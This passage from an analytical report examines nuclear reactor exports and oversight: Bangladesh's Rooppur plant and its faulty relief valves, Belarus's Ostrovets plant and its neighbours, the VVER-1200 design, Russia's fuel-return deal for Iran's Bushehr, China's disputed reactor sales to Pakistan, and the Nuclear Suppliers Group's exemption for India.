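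BAERA licensed Rooppur against a reference plant, Novovoronezh II in south-western Russia. Under this approach, the vendor shows that the new plant copies one that another regulator has licensed, and the buyer's regulator concentrates on the differences. The differences at Rooppur are considerable. The plant stands on soft river sediment, which the builders had to strengthen with cement. Its emergency cooling system releases heat into the outside air, which is much hotter in Bangladesh than in Novovoronezh. Bangladesh's grid is also smaller and less stable than Russia's, so the reactor is more likely to lose its outside power supply.

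Relying on the Russian review of the reference plant is sensible for a small regulator, and the United Arab Emirates did much the same with a South Korean design. But any mistake in the Russian review is likely to be repeated in the Bangladeshi one. The approach also works better if the reference plant has been running for a while, but construction at Rooppur began only nine months after the first reactor at Novovoronezh II entered commercial operation in February 2017. That reactor's generator had failed and been replaced before commercial operation began.

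### The loan and the pressure to start

Russia lent Bangladesh $500 million in 2013 for preparatory work and $11.38 billion in 2016 for construction. Soha's *Nhà máy điện hạt nhân của Bangladesh mang lại bước đột phá* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, gives their rounded total, $11.9 billion, as the size of the Russian loan. The larger loan covers 90 per cent of the $12.65 billion contract. Its interest rate is 1.75 percentage points above LIBOR, then the standard interbank rate, capped at 4 per cent. The loan runs for 28 years, and Bangladesh pays only interest for the first ten.

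At the 4 per cent interest ceiling, the first full year of repayments on the larger loan would be about $1.1 billion, including about $630 million of principal. If both reactors run 90 per cent of the time, that is nearly 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour. The price in foreign currency has not risen, according to bdnews24's *Rooppur's first unit passes physics test, power start-up awaits clearance* (2026), but the taka's fall has added about 260 billion taka to the cost, which is now 1.39 trillion taka.

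With these repayments ahead, and with electricity and gas short in 2026, the government had every reason to want a quick start.

### Starting the first reactor

An IAEA team of 14 experts from eight countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Germany, inspected Rooppur's preparations in August 2025, accompanied by a Russian observer. The team found the staff knowledgeable and professional but recommended better fire safety, closer supervision of operations and better protection of equipment during the tests (IAEA, 2025). The visit allowed Western specialists to examine a Russian-built plant in detail before it was fuelled, but it was neither a regulatory inspection nor a design review.

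Fire safety came up again the following spring. Bangladesh had planned to start loading fuel on 7 April 2026, with its prime minister, Tarique Rahman, and Vladimir Putin joining by video link. On 1 April the project director confirmed that BAERA had not yet approved this. DigiBanglaTech's *Fuel Loading at Rooppur Nuclear Plant Delayed Over Fire Safety Licensing Issues* (2026) attributes the delay to fire safety. BAERA's chairman later referred more vaguely to technical and safety-related issues, according to bdnews24's *Bangladesh regulatory body approves fuel loading for Rooppur Nuclear Power Plant* (2026). The regulator issued the licence on 16 April, and workers had loaded all 163 fuel assemblies by the end of May. The delay was only a few weeks, but a regulator that simply followed orders would probably not have disrupted an event planned for the leaders of both countries.

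The tests then revealed several faults. Engineers had found a problem with a coolant pump before the fuel went in. Daily Observer's *Rooppur testing anomaly not a cause for concern* (2026) reported that they stopped a pressure test on 12 June because of a fault that the operator, Nuclear Power Plant Company Bangladesh, called routine. In July two of the reactor's three pressure relief valves failed.

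A pressurised-water reactor keeps its cooling water liquid at around 300 degrees Celsius by holding it at about 16 megapascals, or 160 times atmospheric pressure. If the pressure rises too far, a small pilot valve opens a larger relief valve to let out steam or water. The relief valve must then close again. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open without the operators realising it, and the core lost its water.

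Nearly six weeks of work failed to fix the valves. On 3 September the science minister, Fakir Mahbub Anam, told reporters that the reactor could not move to the next stage and gave no date for the repair. Prothom Alo's *Rooppur Nuclear Power Plant* reports that he described two options, taking the valves meant for the second reactor or having the Russian vendor make new ones. New valves could take six to eight months, according to the Dhaka newspaper Manab Zamin. Its unnamed sources in the project also said that Russia had first ordered the valves from Ukraine, cancelled because of the war and bought them in Turkey instead. If they are right, the war may have contributed to the fault, but the change of supplier does not prove that the replacements were worse.

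Rosatom sent five specialists. On 30 September the valves passed a test at 16 megapascals, the reactor's normal pressure, and a test at 18 was to follow. In *Rosatom advances nuclear projects abroad*, an article for the Norwegian environmental organisation Bellona, Digges (2026) reports that parts intended for the second reactor went into the first, delaying work on the second. The Bangladeshi newspaper Ajker Patrika mentions only a proposal by the Russian contractor to move one valve, and quotes the head of the operating company as crediting the specialists with solving the problem. It is therefore unclear how much was repaired and how much was replaced.

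BAERA then approved the next stage, and on 11 October the reactor reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, at less than 1 per cent of full power. BAERA cleared the reactor to begin raising power at the end of the month. On 17 November the plant supplied electricity to the grid for the first time, at 350 of its 1,200 megawatts, as World Nuclear News' *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy* (2026) reported. This connection was to last eight to ten hours. A ten-month trial comes before commercial operation, and BAERA must approve its next phase.

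### Weak oversight or successful testing?

The valves failed in a test before the reactor had produced any power, and the plant stayed idle until they worked. Rosatom said in June that commissioning is meant to find such faults. A vendor would naturally take this view, but it is correct. Similar faults occur in Western reactors. In 2020 engineers found cracks in the pilot valves of the pressure relief system at Olkiluoto 3, in Finland.

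The Finns, however, found their cracks before loading fuel. Bangladesh's minister said that engineers completed more than 2,000 tests before the fuel went into Rooppur, according to the Daily Observer (2026). Ideally, one of those tests or the manufacturer's own checks would have exposed a fault in two of three valves. Repairs are also harder with fuel in the reactor, though unused fuel is only slightly radioactive.

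BAERA's contribution is harder to judge. Its inspectors were at the plant in late July, and it withheld approval until the valves had passed. But the contractor ran the tests with the operator, Russian specialists diagnosed the fault, and BAERA has published little about how it checked their conclusions. The events of 2026 suggest that BAERA can delay a project when something is visibly wrong, but not whether it could find a problem that the vendor had missed or chosen not to disclose.

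The people who will run the plant are a greater concern. While preparing the first unit for production, Rosatom wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission with concerns about the post of chief superintendent, which carries responsibility for all technical matters at the plant. Prothom Alo's *Transmission line commissioned, yet Rooppur not ready* reported that Rosatom considered at least 1,072 hours of classroom training and 340 hours of on-the-job training necessary, followed by a year's wait before taking full charge. The Russian vendor was asking for a stricter standard than its customer seemed ready to meet. Manab Zamin's sources also said in September 2026 that several contracts for operating and maintaining the plant were still unsigned.

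### Ostrovets and its neighbours

Belarus started up its first reactor six years before Bangladesh and faced much more hostile scrutiny. The Ostrovets plant is about 20 kilometres from the Lithuanian border and less than 50 from Vilnius, Lithuania's capital. Belarus had also approached Areva and Westinghouse, but an American sale would have required a 123 agreement, which Belarus did not have, and Areva's EPR was too large for the Belarusian grid. Russia got the order and lent most of the money. Lithuania and the European Union therefore had no contract they could use to make demands.

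Lithuania first turned to international law, complaining in 2011 under the Espoo Convention, a United Nations treaty that requires countries to assess a project's cross-border environmental effects and consult their neighbours. The treaty's members found breaches by Belarus in 2014. In February 2019 they ruled again that Belarus had broken the convention, mainly because it had not properly explained why it chose Ostrovets over other sites. By then the first reactor was almost complete. The convention provides no penalty that could have stopped the work, and Belarus continued building.

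In July 2016 contractors at Ostrovets let the first reactor's 330-tonne pressure vessel slip while moving it. The authorities confirmed the accident only after a local activist made it public about two weeks later. Rosatom insisted that the vessel was undamaged, but Belarus refused to use it, and the first reactor received a vessel intended for the second. The government's secrecy was a bad sign, but once the accident was public, the government made Rosatom replace the most important component in the plant, which is more than many critics expected.

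The European stress tests went into more technical detail. After Fukushima, EU regulators examined how each plant would cope with extreme earthquakes and floods and with a long loss of power and cooling. Belarus agreed in 2011 to do the same and sent its report to the European regulators in 2017. Their experts visited in March 2018 and published their findings that July. The findings were favourable overall, but the experts wanted Belarus to reassess the earthquake risk, make cooling more secure in a long blackout and strengthen its preparations for a severe accident.

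Belarus published a plan for carrying out the recommendations in 2019. European experts returned in February 2021 to check seven issues they considered urgent, and found that Belarus had acted on all of them, at least in part. Other measures were not due until later years. That month the European Parliament asked Belarus to complete all the measures before commercial operation, but Belarus put the first reactor into commercial service in June. The European Union had also paid for experts to train and advise the Belarusian regulator for some years. These European experts, who were not suppliers to the plant, probably made it somewhat safer, but they could not make Belarus delay operation until every measure was complete.

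Lithuania also refused to buy the plant's electricity. A 2017 law barred imports from foreign nuclear plants that Lithuania considered unsafe, and on 3 November 2020, the day Ostrovets first supplied the grid, Lithuania stopped trading electricity with Belarus. The boycott was incomplete at first, because Latvia still bought power from Russia and nobody could tell where all of it had been generated. Electricity trade with Russia ended in 2022, and the three Baltic states disconnected from the Russian and Belarusian grid in 2025.

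Belarus lost a market it had hoped to supply and has instead used the power at home to replace Russian gas. The boycott made the plant a worse investment but did not change how Belarus ran it. It may even have weakened Lithuania's bargaining position, because Lithuania was refusing the electricity whether or not Belarus carried out the recommendations, so Belarus could not regain the market by complying.

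The European Union had been far more successful with older Soviet-built reactors. It required Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia to close eight of them as a condition of membership, including both reactors at Ignalina, which had supplied most of Lithuania's electricity. No EU company had sold those reactors either, but the three countries wanted to join badly enough to give up working power stations, while the Belarusian government did not want to join.

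### The rule the United States did not want

The claim that Western exporters raise safety standards assumes that their governments want stricter rules. Switzerland gave those governments a chance to support such rules in 2013, when it proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety. The amendment would have required new plants to be able to avoid releases that cause long-term off-site contamination, even in an accident. It would also have applied this objective to existing plants, whose owners would have had to look for improvements and make them. In April 2014, the convention's members voted to send the proposal to a diplomatic conference.

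Many European governments were sympathetic, and that July the European Union adopted a similar objective in its own binding law. The United States and Russia opposed the amendment. American officials argued that ratification would take years and leave countries bound by different versions of the convention. Their concern was reasonable, since a 2005 amendment to the treaty on the physical protection of nuclear material was still not in force.

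The Americans also had about a hundred old reactors, and the amendment might have obliged the owners to improve them. American rules generally require the regulator to show that a new safety requirement for existing plants is worth its cost. In 2013 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had declined to order filters on the emergency vents of reactors similar to those at Fukushima, although its own staff had recommended them and several European countries already had them.

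At the conference in February 2015, governments dropped the amendment and unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety instead. The declaration keeps most of the Swiss objective for new plants. Under it, existing plants should have regular safety assessments and improvements that are "reasonably practicable or achievable". The declaration is not legally binding, but governments agreed to report on how they apply it at the convention's review meetings.

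Switzerland, which exports no reactors and had decided not to replace its own, pressed for the stricter rule. The United States had much more influence and used it to help defeat the amendment. Its position seems to have had more to do with the reactors its companies owned at home than with those they sold abroad, since the AP1000 would probably have met the objective for new plants easily. A larger Western nuclear industry might give Western governments more influence in such negotiations, but it also gives them more old plants to protect.

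### How the VVER-1200 compares

The VVER-1200 is nominally in the same generation as the EPR and the AP1000. It combines the usual pumps and diesel generators with passive systems, which work without power or operators. The passive systems at Rooppur differ from those at Ostrovets.

| | VVER-1200 | EPR | AP1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling if the normal and main emergency power supplies fail | Passive: outside air removes the heat at Rooppur, tanks of water at Ostrovets | Additional diesel generators | Passive: stored water and natural circulation, for three days |
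| If the core melts | A steel container under the reactor catches it | It spreads over a cooled area beneath the reactor | Water around the vessel is meant to keep it inside |
| Containment | Double concrete shell | Double concrete shell | Steel shell inside a concrete building |

The designers of the EPR, AP1000 and VVER-1200 all estimate less than one chance in a million per year of serious core damage. These estimates depend on the vendors' assumptions and are too uncertain to rank the designs. The designs differ more clearly in their protection against aircraft. The EPR and the revised AP1000 can withstand a large airliner, while the standard VVER-1200 was designed for a light aircraft. Rosatom offered stronger protection to Finland, where the regulator required it. A country with stricter rules can therefore get a better plant from the same vendor, but a newcomer that relies on the reference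 plant may not think to ask for one.

### Are Russian-built plants run less safely?

The six VVER-1200 reactors in Russia and Belarus have run commercially for a combined total of about forty years without a serious accident. That record is too short to confirm the designers' safety claims, because even a reactor a thousand times more likely to suffer core damage than they claim would probably have run that long without any.

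The first Russian VVER reactors had no Western-style containment building, which is largely why the European Union wanted several of them closed. But when Finland bought two Soviet reactors for its Loviisa plant in the 1970s, it insisted on Western control systems and a containment building based on a Westinghouse design. Loviisa's reactors have been among the more reliable in the world. The most serious incident at Hungary's Russian-built Paks plant, in 2003, damaged thirty fuel assemblies in a cleaning tank that Framatome had designed and was operating.

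There seems to be no good public comparison of reactor safety by the vendor's nationality. Reactor operators review one another's plants through an international association, but keep the results confidential. Governments report incidents and rate their severity themselves, so a country with an honest regulator can look worse than one that doesn't report its incidents. Russia's generous loans also attract countries that are new to nuclear power and have inexperienced regulators. If Russian-built plants did have more incidents, some of the difference would be due to the buyers.

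The buyer makes a large difference to construction. A VVER-1200 at Tianwan in China joined the grid in October 2026, less than five and a half years after construction began, while Rooppur's first reactor took nine years. Dmitry Gorchakov, a nuclear analyst whom Digges cites, attributes the difference largely to how much of the project the Chinese handle themselves. In Bangladesh, Rosatom does nearly everything, so its customer can do little when parts are late or faulty.

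Some dangers come from Russia itself, above all its military occupation of the Zaporizhzhia plant in Ukraine. The peacetime evidence for the safety half of the claim is weak, though. Turkish inspectors made a Russian owner redo defective concrete at Akkuyu, Belarus rejected a pressure vessel, and Bangladesh waited for its valves. In all three cases somebody found the fault, but it will take many years of operation to learn how well these new regulators find others.

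## Bushehr and Chashma: what Russia and China required of Iran and Pakistan

Turkey, Bangladesh and Belarus gave Russia little reason to worry about weapons, because all three had joined the NPT and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. Iran and Pakistan were much more worrying customers. Iran belonged to the treaty but was secretly preparing to enrich uranium while Russia worked on the reactor at Bushehr. Pakistan had never joined, tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and keeps inspectors out of the plants that produce material for them. China has completed six power reactors there and is building a seventh. If Russian and Chinese sales have weakened the rules against spreading nuclear weapons, the effect should be visible in Iran and Pakistan.

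### How Russia came to finish Bushehr

The West German company Kraftwerk Union began building the Bushehr plant, on Iran's Gulf coast, in 1975 and abandoned it after the 1979 revolution. Iraqi aircraft bombed the unfinished buildings in the war that followed. When Iran wanted to resume construction, the United States had decided that nobody should supply it, and persuaded Germany to stay out. Western companies therefore lost the order because of American policy, not because a rival was cheaper. Russia, whose nuclear ministry badly needed money, was willing to supply Iran.

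In January 1995 Russia agreed to complete one 1,000-megawatt reactor at Bushehr for about $800 million. Chuen's *Russian Nuclear Exports to Iran*, written in early 2003, reports that a secret protocol also promised Iran research reactors, a fuel factory and a centrifuge plant for enriching uranium. The centrifuge plant would have been far more dangerous than the reactor. After American protests, Russia promised to limit itself to the one reactor, its fuel and training. The United States had no reactor trade with Iran or Russia, but it had financial leverage over Russia because it was buying uranium from dismantled Russian warheads and helping to pay for security at Russian nuclear sites.

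Washington could not get Russia to give up Bushehr itself. In 2002 American officials offered to let Russia store used fuel of American origin from other countries, a business worth more than $10 billion by some estimates. But that income was uncertain, while Russia had already lent Iran money for the plant and hoped to sell it more reactors. In July 2002 the Russian prime minister signed a draft plan for five more reactors in Iran (Kerr 2002, *U.S. Irked by Potential Growth in Russian Nuclear Aid to Iran*). Russia could also see what had happened to Ukraine, which had cancelled a turbine contract for Bushehr at American urging. According to Chuen, Ukraine later complained that the compensation scheme had brought it no investment or jobs.

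### Plutonium and the 2005 agreement

Most of the uranium in reactor fuel is uranium-238, and some of it absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reactor of Bushehr's size discharges about 20 tonnes of used fuel a year, of which roughly 1 per cent, or 200 kilograms, is plutonium. The IAEA assumes that a country could make a bomb with 8 kilograms. John Bolton, then the State Department's senior arms control official, told Congress in 2003 that Iran could build over 80 weapons after running the reactor for five or six years. His estimate was, if anything, low, since these figures imply about 125 to 150.

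To extract plutonium from the used fuel, Iran would first have needed a reprocessing plant, and it had none that anyone knew of, though it had done reprocessing experiments. Fuel that stays in a power reactor for years also builds up heavier forms of plutonium, which make a bomb harder to design. The more realistic danger was that Iran might gradually build up a nuclear industry under the NPT, then leave the treaty and process the used fuel. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Russia, Iran Sign Pacts on Nuclear Plant* feared this. Regular removal of used fuel from a country limits how much plutonium it would have available if it left the treaty.

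Environmental groups revealed in 2002 that Russia's original deal did not require Iran to return used fuel, according to Bellona's *Another Russia-Linked Nuclear Power Plant Is at Risk From War*. Russian law had allowed the import of foreign used fuel for storage and reprocessing only since 2001. Moscow promised Washington that it would take the fuel, but in December 2002 its atomic energy minister reached an agreement with Iran and did not sign it, according to Kucia's *Russia, Iran Finalize Spent Fuel Agreement*. The argument lasted two more years. In February 2005 Putin promised President Bush that Russia would stop assisting Iran if Tehran did not return the fuel, according to RIA Novosti (2005). The signing was still delayed by a day because Russia and Iran disagreed about deadlines for returning it.

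Under the agreement of 27 February 2005, Russia would supply fuel for ten years and Iran would return it after use. According to DW's *Iran Signs Russian Nuclear Deal*, the deal covered about 100 tonnes of fuel, which Russia would deliver only when the plant was ready to load it. Iran would therefore not hold a large stock of fresh low-enriched uranium that it could enrich further.

Used fuel is too hot and radioactive to transport straight away. In the Arms Control Association's *Iran, Russia Reach Nuclear Agreement*, a Russian expert assumes two years of cooling, while other Russian officials had told the Americans it would take three to five. At 20 tonnes of used fuel a year, Iran would always have between 40 and 100 tonnes in its ponds, containing 400 to 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, even if Russia took back each batch as soon as it had cooled.

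It is unclear whether any used fuel has gone back to Russia. When the plant was due to start in 2006, the Russian expert expected the first return in 2011 at the earliest, but the plant did not join the grid until 2011. Rzeczpospolita's *Uran do irańskich instalacji jądrowych może trafić do Rosji*, a Polish newspaper report from February 2026, says that Rosatom collects the used fuel but gives no date or quantity. On 20 November 2026, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that Moscow had told Washington and Tehran it could take away part of Iran's used fuel, which suggests that much of it is still in Iran.

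No Western vendor could have offered Iran a better arrangement. *Russia's Nuclear Energy Exports* (Schepers 2019) describes Rosatom as the only supplier able to take used fuel from foreign customers. Russia reprocesses the fuel, keeps the plutonium and sends back only the waste.

### From opposition to acceptance

In July 2002 American officials said they would drop their public objections to Bushehr if Russia reduced the risks, for example by requiring Iran to return the fuel. The Bush administration did not criticise the 2005 agreement, and a State Department spokesman described a "convergence" of American and Russian views on Iran. In December 2006 the United States supported the UN Security Council's first sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme, which exempted light-water reactors such as Bushehr and their fuel. When Russia delivered the first fuel a year later, Bush welcomed the delivery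 and argued that Iran now had no need to enrich its own uranium.

Washington spent years trying to stop the plant, then ended up using it as an argument against Iranian enrichment. It had also obtained an important condition of supply for a sale that involved no American company. It succeeded partly because Russia also did not want Iran to have nuclear weapons and could accept the condition without losing the order.

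The Americans had less success in getting Russia to withhold the fuel agreement until Iran concluded an Additional Protocol. Russia hinted that it might, but the Arms Control Association found it unclear how firmly Russia linked the two. Iran signed a protocol in December 2003, after inspectors had uncovered its secret enrichment work, but has never ratified it. Iran applied the protocol voluntarily until 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021. Russia kept supplying the plant in the years when Iran was not applying it.

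Russia may have delayed Bushehr to put pressure on Iran. In September 2006 the two countries agreed that the fuel would arrive by March 2007 and the reactor would start that September. According to Kerr's *Russia, Iran Sign Deal to Fuel Bushehr Reactor*, American and European officials believed that Moscow was deliberately slowing the work. Russian officials blamed technical problems and later complained of late payments, while the head of Iran's nuclear organisation also blamed the contractor's incompetence. The reactor did not supply the grid until September 2011, by which time Iran had gone from a few hundred centrifuges to several thousand.

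If Russia was using the plant as leverage, the leverage did not work. Iran has large reserves of oil and gas and could do without one reactor. Chuen had predicted in 2003 that Tehran would not let its programme depend on foreign fuel, and that the threat of losing Bushehr might not be enough. Each delay also gave the Iranian government another reason to say it could not rely on foreigners for fuel.

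### Where the centrifuges came from

In the early 1970s a Pakistani metallurgist, Abdul Qadeer Khan, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, the European enrichment company. He took centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for weapons. Khan's network began selling designs and parts to Iran in 1987 and sold more in the 1990s. China sold Iran some uranium in 1991. It also provided designs for a plant at Isfahan that turns uranium into the gas centrifuges need. Iran bought much of the remaining equipment covertly, some of it from Western companies.

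The enrichment plant at Natanz, which an Iranian opposition group exposed in August 2002, therefore owed much more to a theft from a European company than to Russia's reactor. Bushehr may have helped in less visible ways. Chuen worried that Iran would use the project as cover for buying weapons technology, and criticised Moscow for making little effort to find or prosecute Russian firms that sold such technology. But there is no public evidence that Iran's centrifuges came through the reactor contract.

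China's dealings with Iran offer some of the best support for the claim that Western exports bring influence. China wanted American reactor technology, but its 1985 nuclear agreement with the United States had never been implemented. In October 1997 China promised Washington that it would start no new nuclear projects in Iran, and President Clinton then moved to activate the agreement. The prospect of American sales had helped to change China's behaviour, though Iran already had the Chinese designs for Isfahan. Russia had its own reactors and did not need American ones, so Washington could not make Moscow a similar offer.

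### Bushehr after the strikes

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025, but not Bushehr. They probably considered it less of a threat, and they also had good reason not to hit a working reactor. A second American and Israeli offensive began on 28 February 2026. The IAEA said a projectile hit a structure about 350 metres from the reactor on 17 March, according to RMF24's *Rosyjska ruletka*.

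Rosatom had 639 employees at Bushehr before the war, according to Kommersant's *«Росатом» намерен довести до 200 число сотрудников на АЭС «Бушер» в Иране*. By May only 20 remained, although the reactor was running at full power and about 2,200 Iranian contractors had returned to the adjacent construction site, according to Rosatom figures in Eruygur (2026), *Russia's Rosatom says construction of 2nd power unit at Iran's Bushehr plant*. In November Tehran Times' *Rosatom to increase workforce at Bushehr nuclear plant to 300* put the number of Russian staff at 180. Iran reconnected the reactor to the grid on 24 November after refuelling and repairs with Rosatom's help, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Bushehr NPP resumes electricity supply to Iran's power grid*.

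Russia is selling Iran more reactors. It is building a second reactor at Bushehr and making parts for a third under a 2014 contract. On 26 September 2025 a Rosatom company signed a $25 billion agreement for four more at Sirik, in Hormozgan province. By then Iran had restricted inspectors' access to the bombed sites. UN sanctions returned the day after the signing because Britain, France and Germany had accused Iran of breaking its 2015 nuclear deal. The old exemption for light-water reactors probably makes the Sirik sale lawful. The plant may never be built, but the agreement is the clearest sign that Moscow will sign new reactor deals with a government in open dispute with the IAEA.

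Russia has also repeatedly offered to take Iran's enriched uranium, as it did under the 2015 deal. Iran refused to consider this in July 2025. In February 2026 Tehran itself raised the idea with Moscow, according to newspaper reports cited by Rzeczpospolita. Rosatom's head, Alexey Likhachev, told Izvestia in May that Russia could buy the material or exchange it for natural or less enriched uranium, Lenta.ru reported. He put the amount at just over 400 kilograms, enriched to 60 per cent. If Iran enriched it further, it would be enough for about nine bombs by the IAEA's usual yardstick. In November the Russian ambassador in Tehran said the offer still stood, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT, so Iran had evidently not accepted it.

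Whatever Moscow's motives, Iran is more likely to hand its uranium to Russia, which fuels its reactor, than to the United States, which bombed its enrichment plants. That may make Russia useful to the United States, but it also gives Russia a role in any settlement.

### What Russia asks of other buyers

The sale to Iran may be a poor guide to Russian practice because the United States watched it so closely. Schepers, then at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, looked at Russia's terms of sale more generally and asked whether Russia's rise as an exporter had weakened the world's nuclear rules.

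All of Russia's framework agreements contain the commitments on peaceful use, physical protection and safeguards that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) guidelines call for. Every buyer except India must belong to the NPT and have full-scope safeguards. Since 2011 the agreements have also included the group's tighter controls on enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States had wanted the NSG to ban the sale of this technology to countries that did not already have it and to make the Additional Protocol a condition of supply, but the group adopted neither proposal.

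Russia itself has not demanded that Iran or Egypt adopt the protocol. Its framework agreements also do not require buyers to join the conventions on nuclear safety, waste and security. When Schepers wrote, Iran and Egypt had ratified none of these conventions, while India, Bangladesh and Turkey had ratified all but the one on used fuel and waste. Few other suppliers formally require buyers to join them, and the supplier countries resisted calls to make the safety convention mandatory.

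| Condition | Russia | China, in Pakistan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on the reactor and its fuel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full-scope safeguards | Yes, except for India | No | Yes, except for India |
| Additional Protocol | Not from Iran or Egypt | No | Not a legal requirement, but the UAE had to have one |
| Limits on enrichment and reprocessing | Since 2011, NSG controls on the technology | None known beyond safeguards on what China supplies | Consent needed for American-supplied material; the UAE gave up both |
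| Return of used fuel | Required of Iran, offered to some others | None known | No |

Schepers concludes that claims that Russian exports have lowered global standards "appear thus far to be unfounded". She thinks it disingenuous to single out Russia, since other suppliers deal with most of the same countries, and the United States has nuclear agreements with both Egypt and India. She worries more about the prospective buyers, several of which have poor export controls, have joined few conventions or are close to wars. Russia has gone further with some of them than other suppliers have.

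Schepers's evidence shows that Russia meets the common minimum, but it cannot show whether that minimum would be higher if American companies had Russia's customers. An American vendor might have got Egypt to accept an Additional Protocol, or might have lost the sale. She also deals mainly with the terms of agreements, and much less with whether Moscow enforces them.

Even so, her account fits Stulberg and Darsey's finding that Russian conditions have tightened since 2010. The Soviet Union was laxer in the 1950s, when, according to *The rise of the autocratic nuclear marketplace*, it tried to outbid the United States by offering nuclear help with fewer safeguards. It reconsidered after China used Soviet aid to develop nuclear weapons, much as Canada did after India's test.

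### Chinese reactors in Pakistan

Western suppliers had left Pakistan well before China arrived. Canada built a small power reactor at Karachi, which opened in 1972, but cut off fuel and parts in 1976 when Pakistan refused full-scope safeguards. Pakistan learned to make the fuel itself and ran the reactor until 2021. France abandoned a reprocessing plant at Chashma in 1978 under American pressure, though in 1990 it offered to sell Pakistan a power reactor. In 1992 the NSG adopted its full-scope safeguards rule, which Pakistan could not meet without opening its weapons plants to inspectors.

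China signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Pakistan in 1986 and a contract for the first Chashma reactor in 1991, when it was not yet a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). It applied to join in early 2004. That February, A. Q. Khan confessed on Pakistani television to selling nuclear technology abroad. On 5 May China and Pakistan signed a contract for Chashma 2, and later that month the NSG agreed to admit China. Beijing told the other members it was committed to building Chashma 2 and to supplying fuel and services for Pakistan's existing safeguarded reactors. They accepted this, and the United States, which wanted China inside the group, supported its entry.

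The dispute began in earnest in 2010, when it became clear that China would build Chashma 3 and 4. China invoked the guidelines' exemption for earlier agreements, saying its existing framework agreement with Pakistan covered the new reactors. American officials replied that the exemption covered only the projects China had listed in 2004, and that any others needed the whole group's approval.

China has not published the agreement, so outsiders cannot check whether it mentions later reactors. But even if it does, the objectors have the better argument, because the exemption allowed suppliers to keep promises they had already made, and China had no contract for Chashma 3 and 4 when it joined. China's reading would also let a government sign one broad agreement the day before joining and sell reactors under it indefinitely.

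China did not ask for the group's approval. It began building both reactors in 2011, after the IAEA's board approved safeguards for them, and relied on the same argument when it sold Pakistan two much larger reactors at Karachi in 2013.

| Reactors | Approximate size | Contract or agreement | Construction began | First power | Position under the 1992 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chashma 1 | 300 MW | 1991 | 1993 | 2000 | Agreed before the rule existed |
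| Chashma 2 | 300 MW | May 2004 | 2005 | 2011 | Agreed just before China joined, and disclosed |
| Chashma 3 and 4 | 300 MW each | 2009–10 | 2011 | 2016 and 2017 | Disputed |
| Karachi 2 and 3 | 1,100 MW each | 2013 | 2015 and 2016 | 2021 and 2022 | Disputed |
| Chashma 5 | 1,200 MW | 2023 | December 2024 | due in 2030 | The same objection applies |

China and Pakistan have continued with Chashma 5, a Hualong One reactor. Business Recorder's *1,200MW electricity* reported that builders poured the first concrete on 30 December 2024, after Pakistan's regulator issued a licence. China supplies the enriched uranium for the Chashma plants, according to The Media Line's *Pakistan Breaks Ground on $3.7B Chashma-5 Nuclear Project With China's Aid*. Gulf News' *Pakistan's new nuclear plant takes shape ahead of time* reported that workers placed the dome on the containment building ahead of schedule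 in November 2026, and that Pakistan expects electricity from the reactor in September 2030.

On 4 March 2026 the IAEA's board, on which the United States sits, approved safeguards for Chashma 5. Pakistan's foreign ministry said the decision was unanimous and reflected international confidence in the country's adherence to nonproliferation obligations, according to Geo News' *IAEA endorses Chashma Unit-5 safeguards, underscores Pakistan's nuclear safety record*. The vote is weaker evidence of confidence than the ministry suggested, because a government that objected to the sale would still want inspectors at the reactor. Blocking safeguards would not have stopped China from building it. By 2026, however, objections to the sale had become very muted.

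China mainly requires Pakistan to accept safeguards on each reactor and its fuel. There is no public evidence that Pakistan has taken plutonium for weapons from a Chinese-built power reactor. It makes its weapons plutonium in separate reactors at Khushab, which inspectors do not visit. But China's reactor sales damaged the bargain behind the 1992 rule, under which countries that wanted foreign reactors had to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. Pakistan kept its weapons and now gets 18 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, nearly all of it made possible by China.

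China has faced no visible penalty over Chashma. The NSG decides by consensus, so China could block any finding against itself. The United States had some leverage because Westinghouse was building four reactors in China in 2010, under an agreement that allowed Washington to restrict exports. But the Obama administration did not make that trade conditional on Chashma. It wanted China's vote for new sanctions on Iran, which the Security Council adopted that June, and it may not have wanted to risk the Westinghouse contract.

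### The exemption for India

Russia had stretched the 1992 rule before China did. In 1998 it signed a contract for two reactors at Kudankulam, in southern India, saying it was carrying out a 1988 agreement. Schepers notes that the United States strongly contested this. In 2001 Russia also sent fuel to India's Tarapur plant, claiming an exception for safety emergencies, although nearly all other NSG members had objected. Russia too faced no serious consequences.

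The United States then set about changing the rule. In July 2005 President Bush promised Indian Prime Minister Manmohan Singh full civilian nuclear trade. Miller and Volpe say Bush's officials hoped to help the American nuclear industry and to gain a partner against a rising China. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol, continue its voluntary pause in nuclear testing and not sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to countries without it.

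Austria, Ireland and New Zealand pressed for tougher terms when the NSG met in Vienna in September 2008, including an automatic end to trade if India tested another nuclear weapon. After intense American pressure, the group agreed to the exemption without that condition. The American agreement with India that followed allows reprocessing of American-supplied material, which the United States usually resists.

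The United States at least asked the group's permission, which China has not done. India also accepted new obligations and, unlike Pakistan, had no Khan network in its past. But the exemption was seriously flawed because eight Indian reactors stayed outside safeguards, and imported uranium let India save its own scarce supply for weapons. Pakistan asked for the same treatment, but Bush refused. Within two years China was preparing to build Chashma 3 and 4, and it had become harder for Washington to argue that the rule applied equally to every country.

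The exemption also helped Russia, which could now sell reactors to India without relying on the 1988 agreement and is building four at Kudankulam.

### Fewer Western sales or favoured partners?

The fall in Western sales does little to explain these exceptions. American reactor exports were already scarce when the NSG adopted the 1992 rule, and they remained so when the United States persuaded 44 other governments to exempt India. American law barred American companies from selling reactors to Pakistan, so even a larger American industry would not have competed for Chashma. The United States and China made the clearest exceptions of the great powers, each for a country it valued as a partner.

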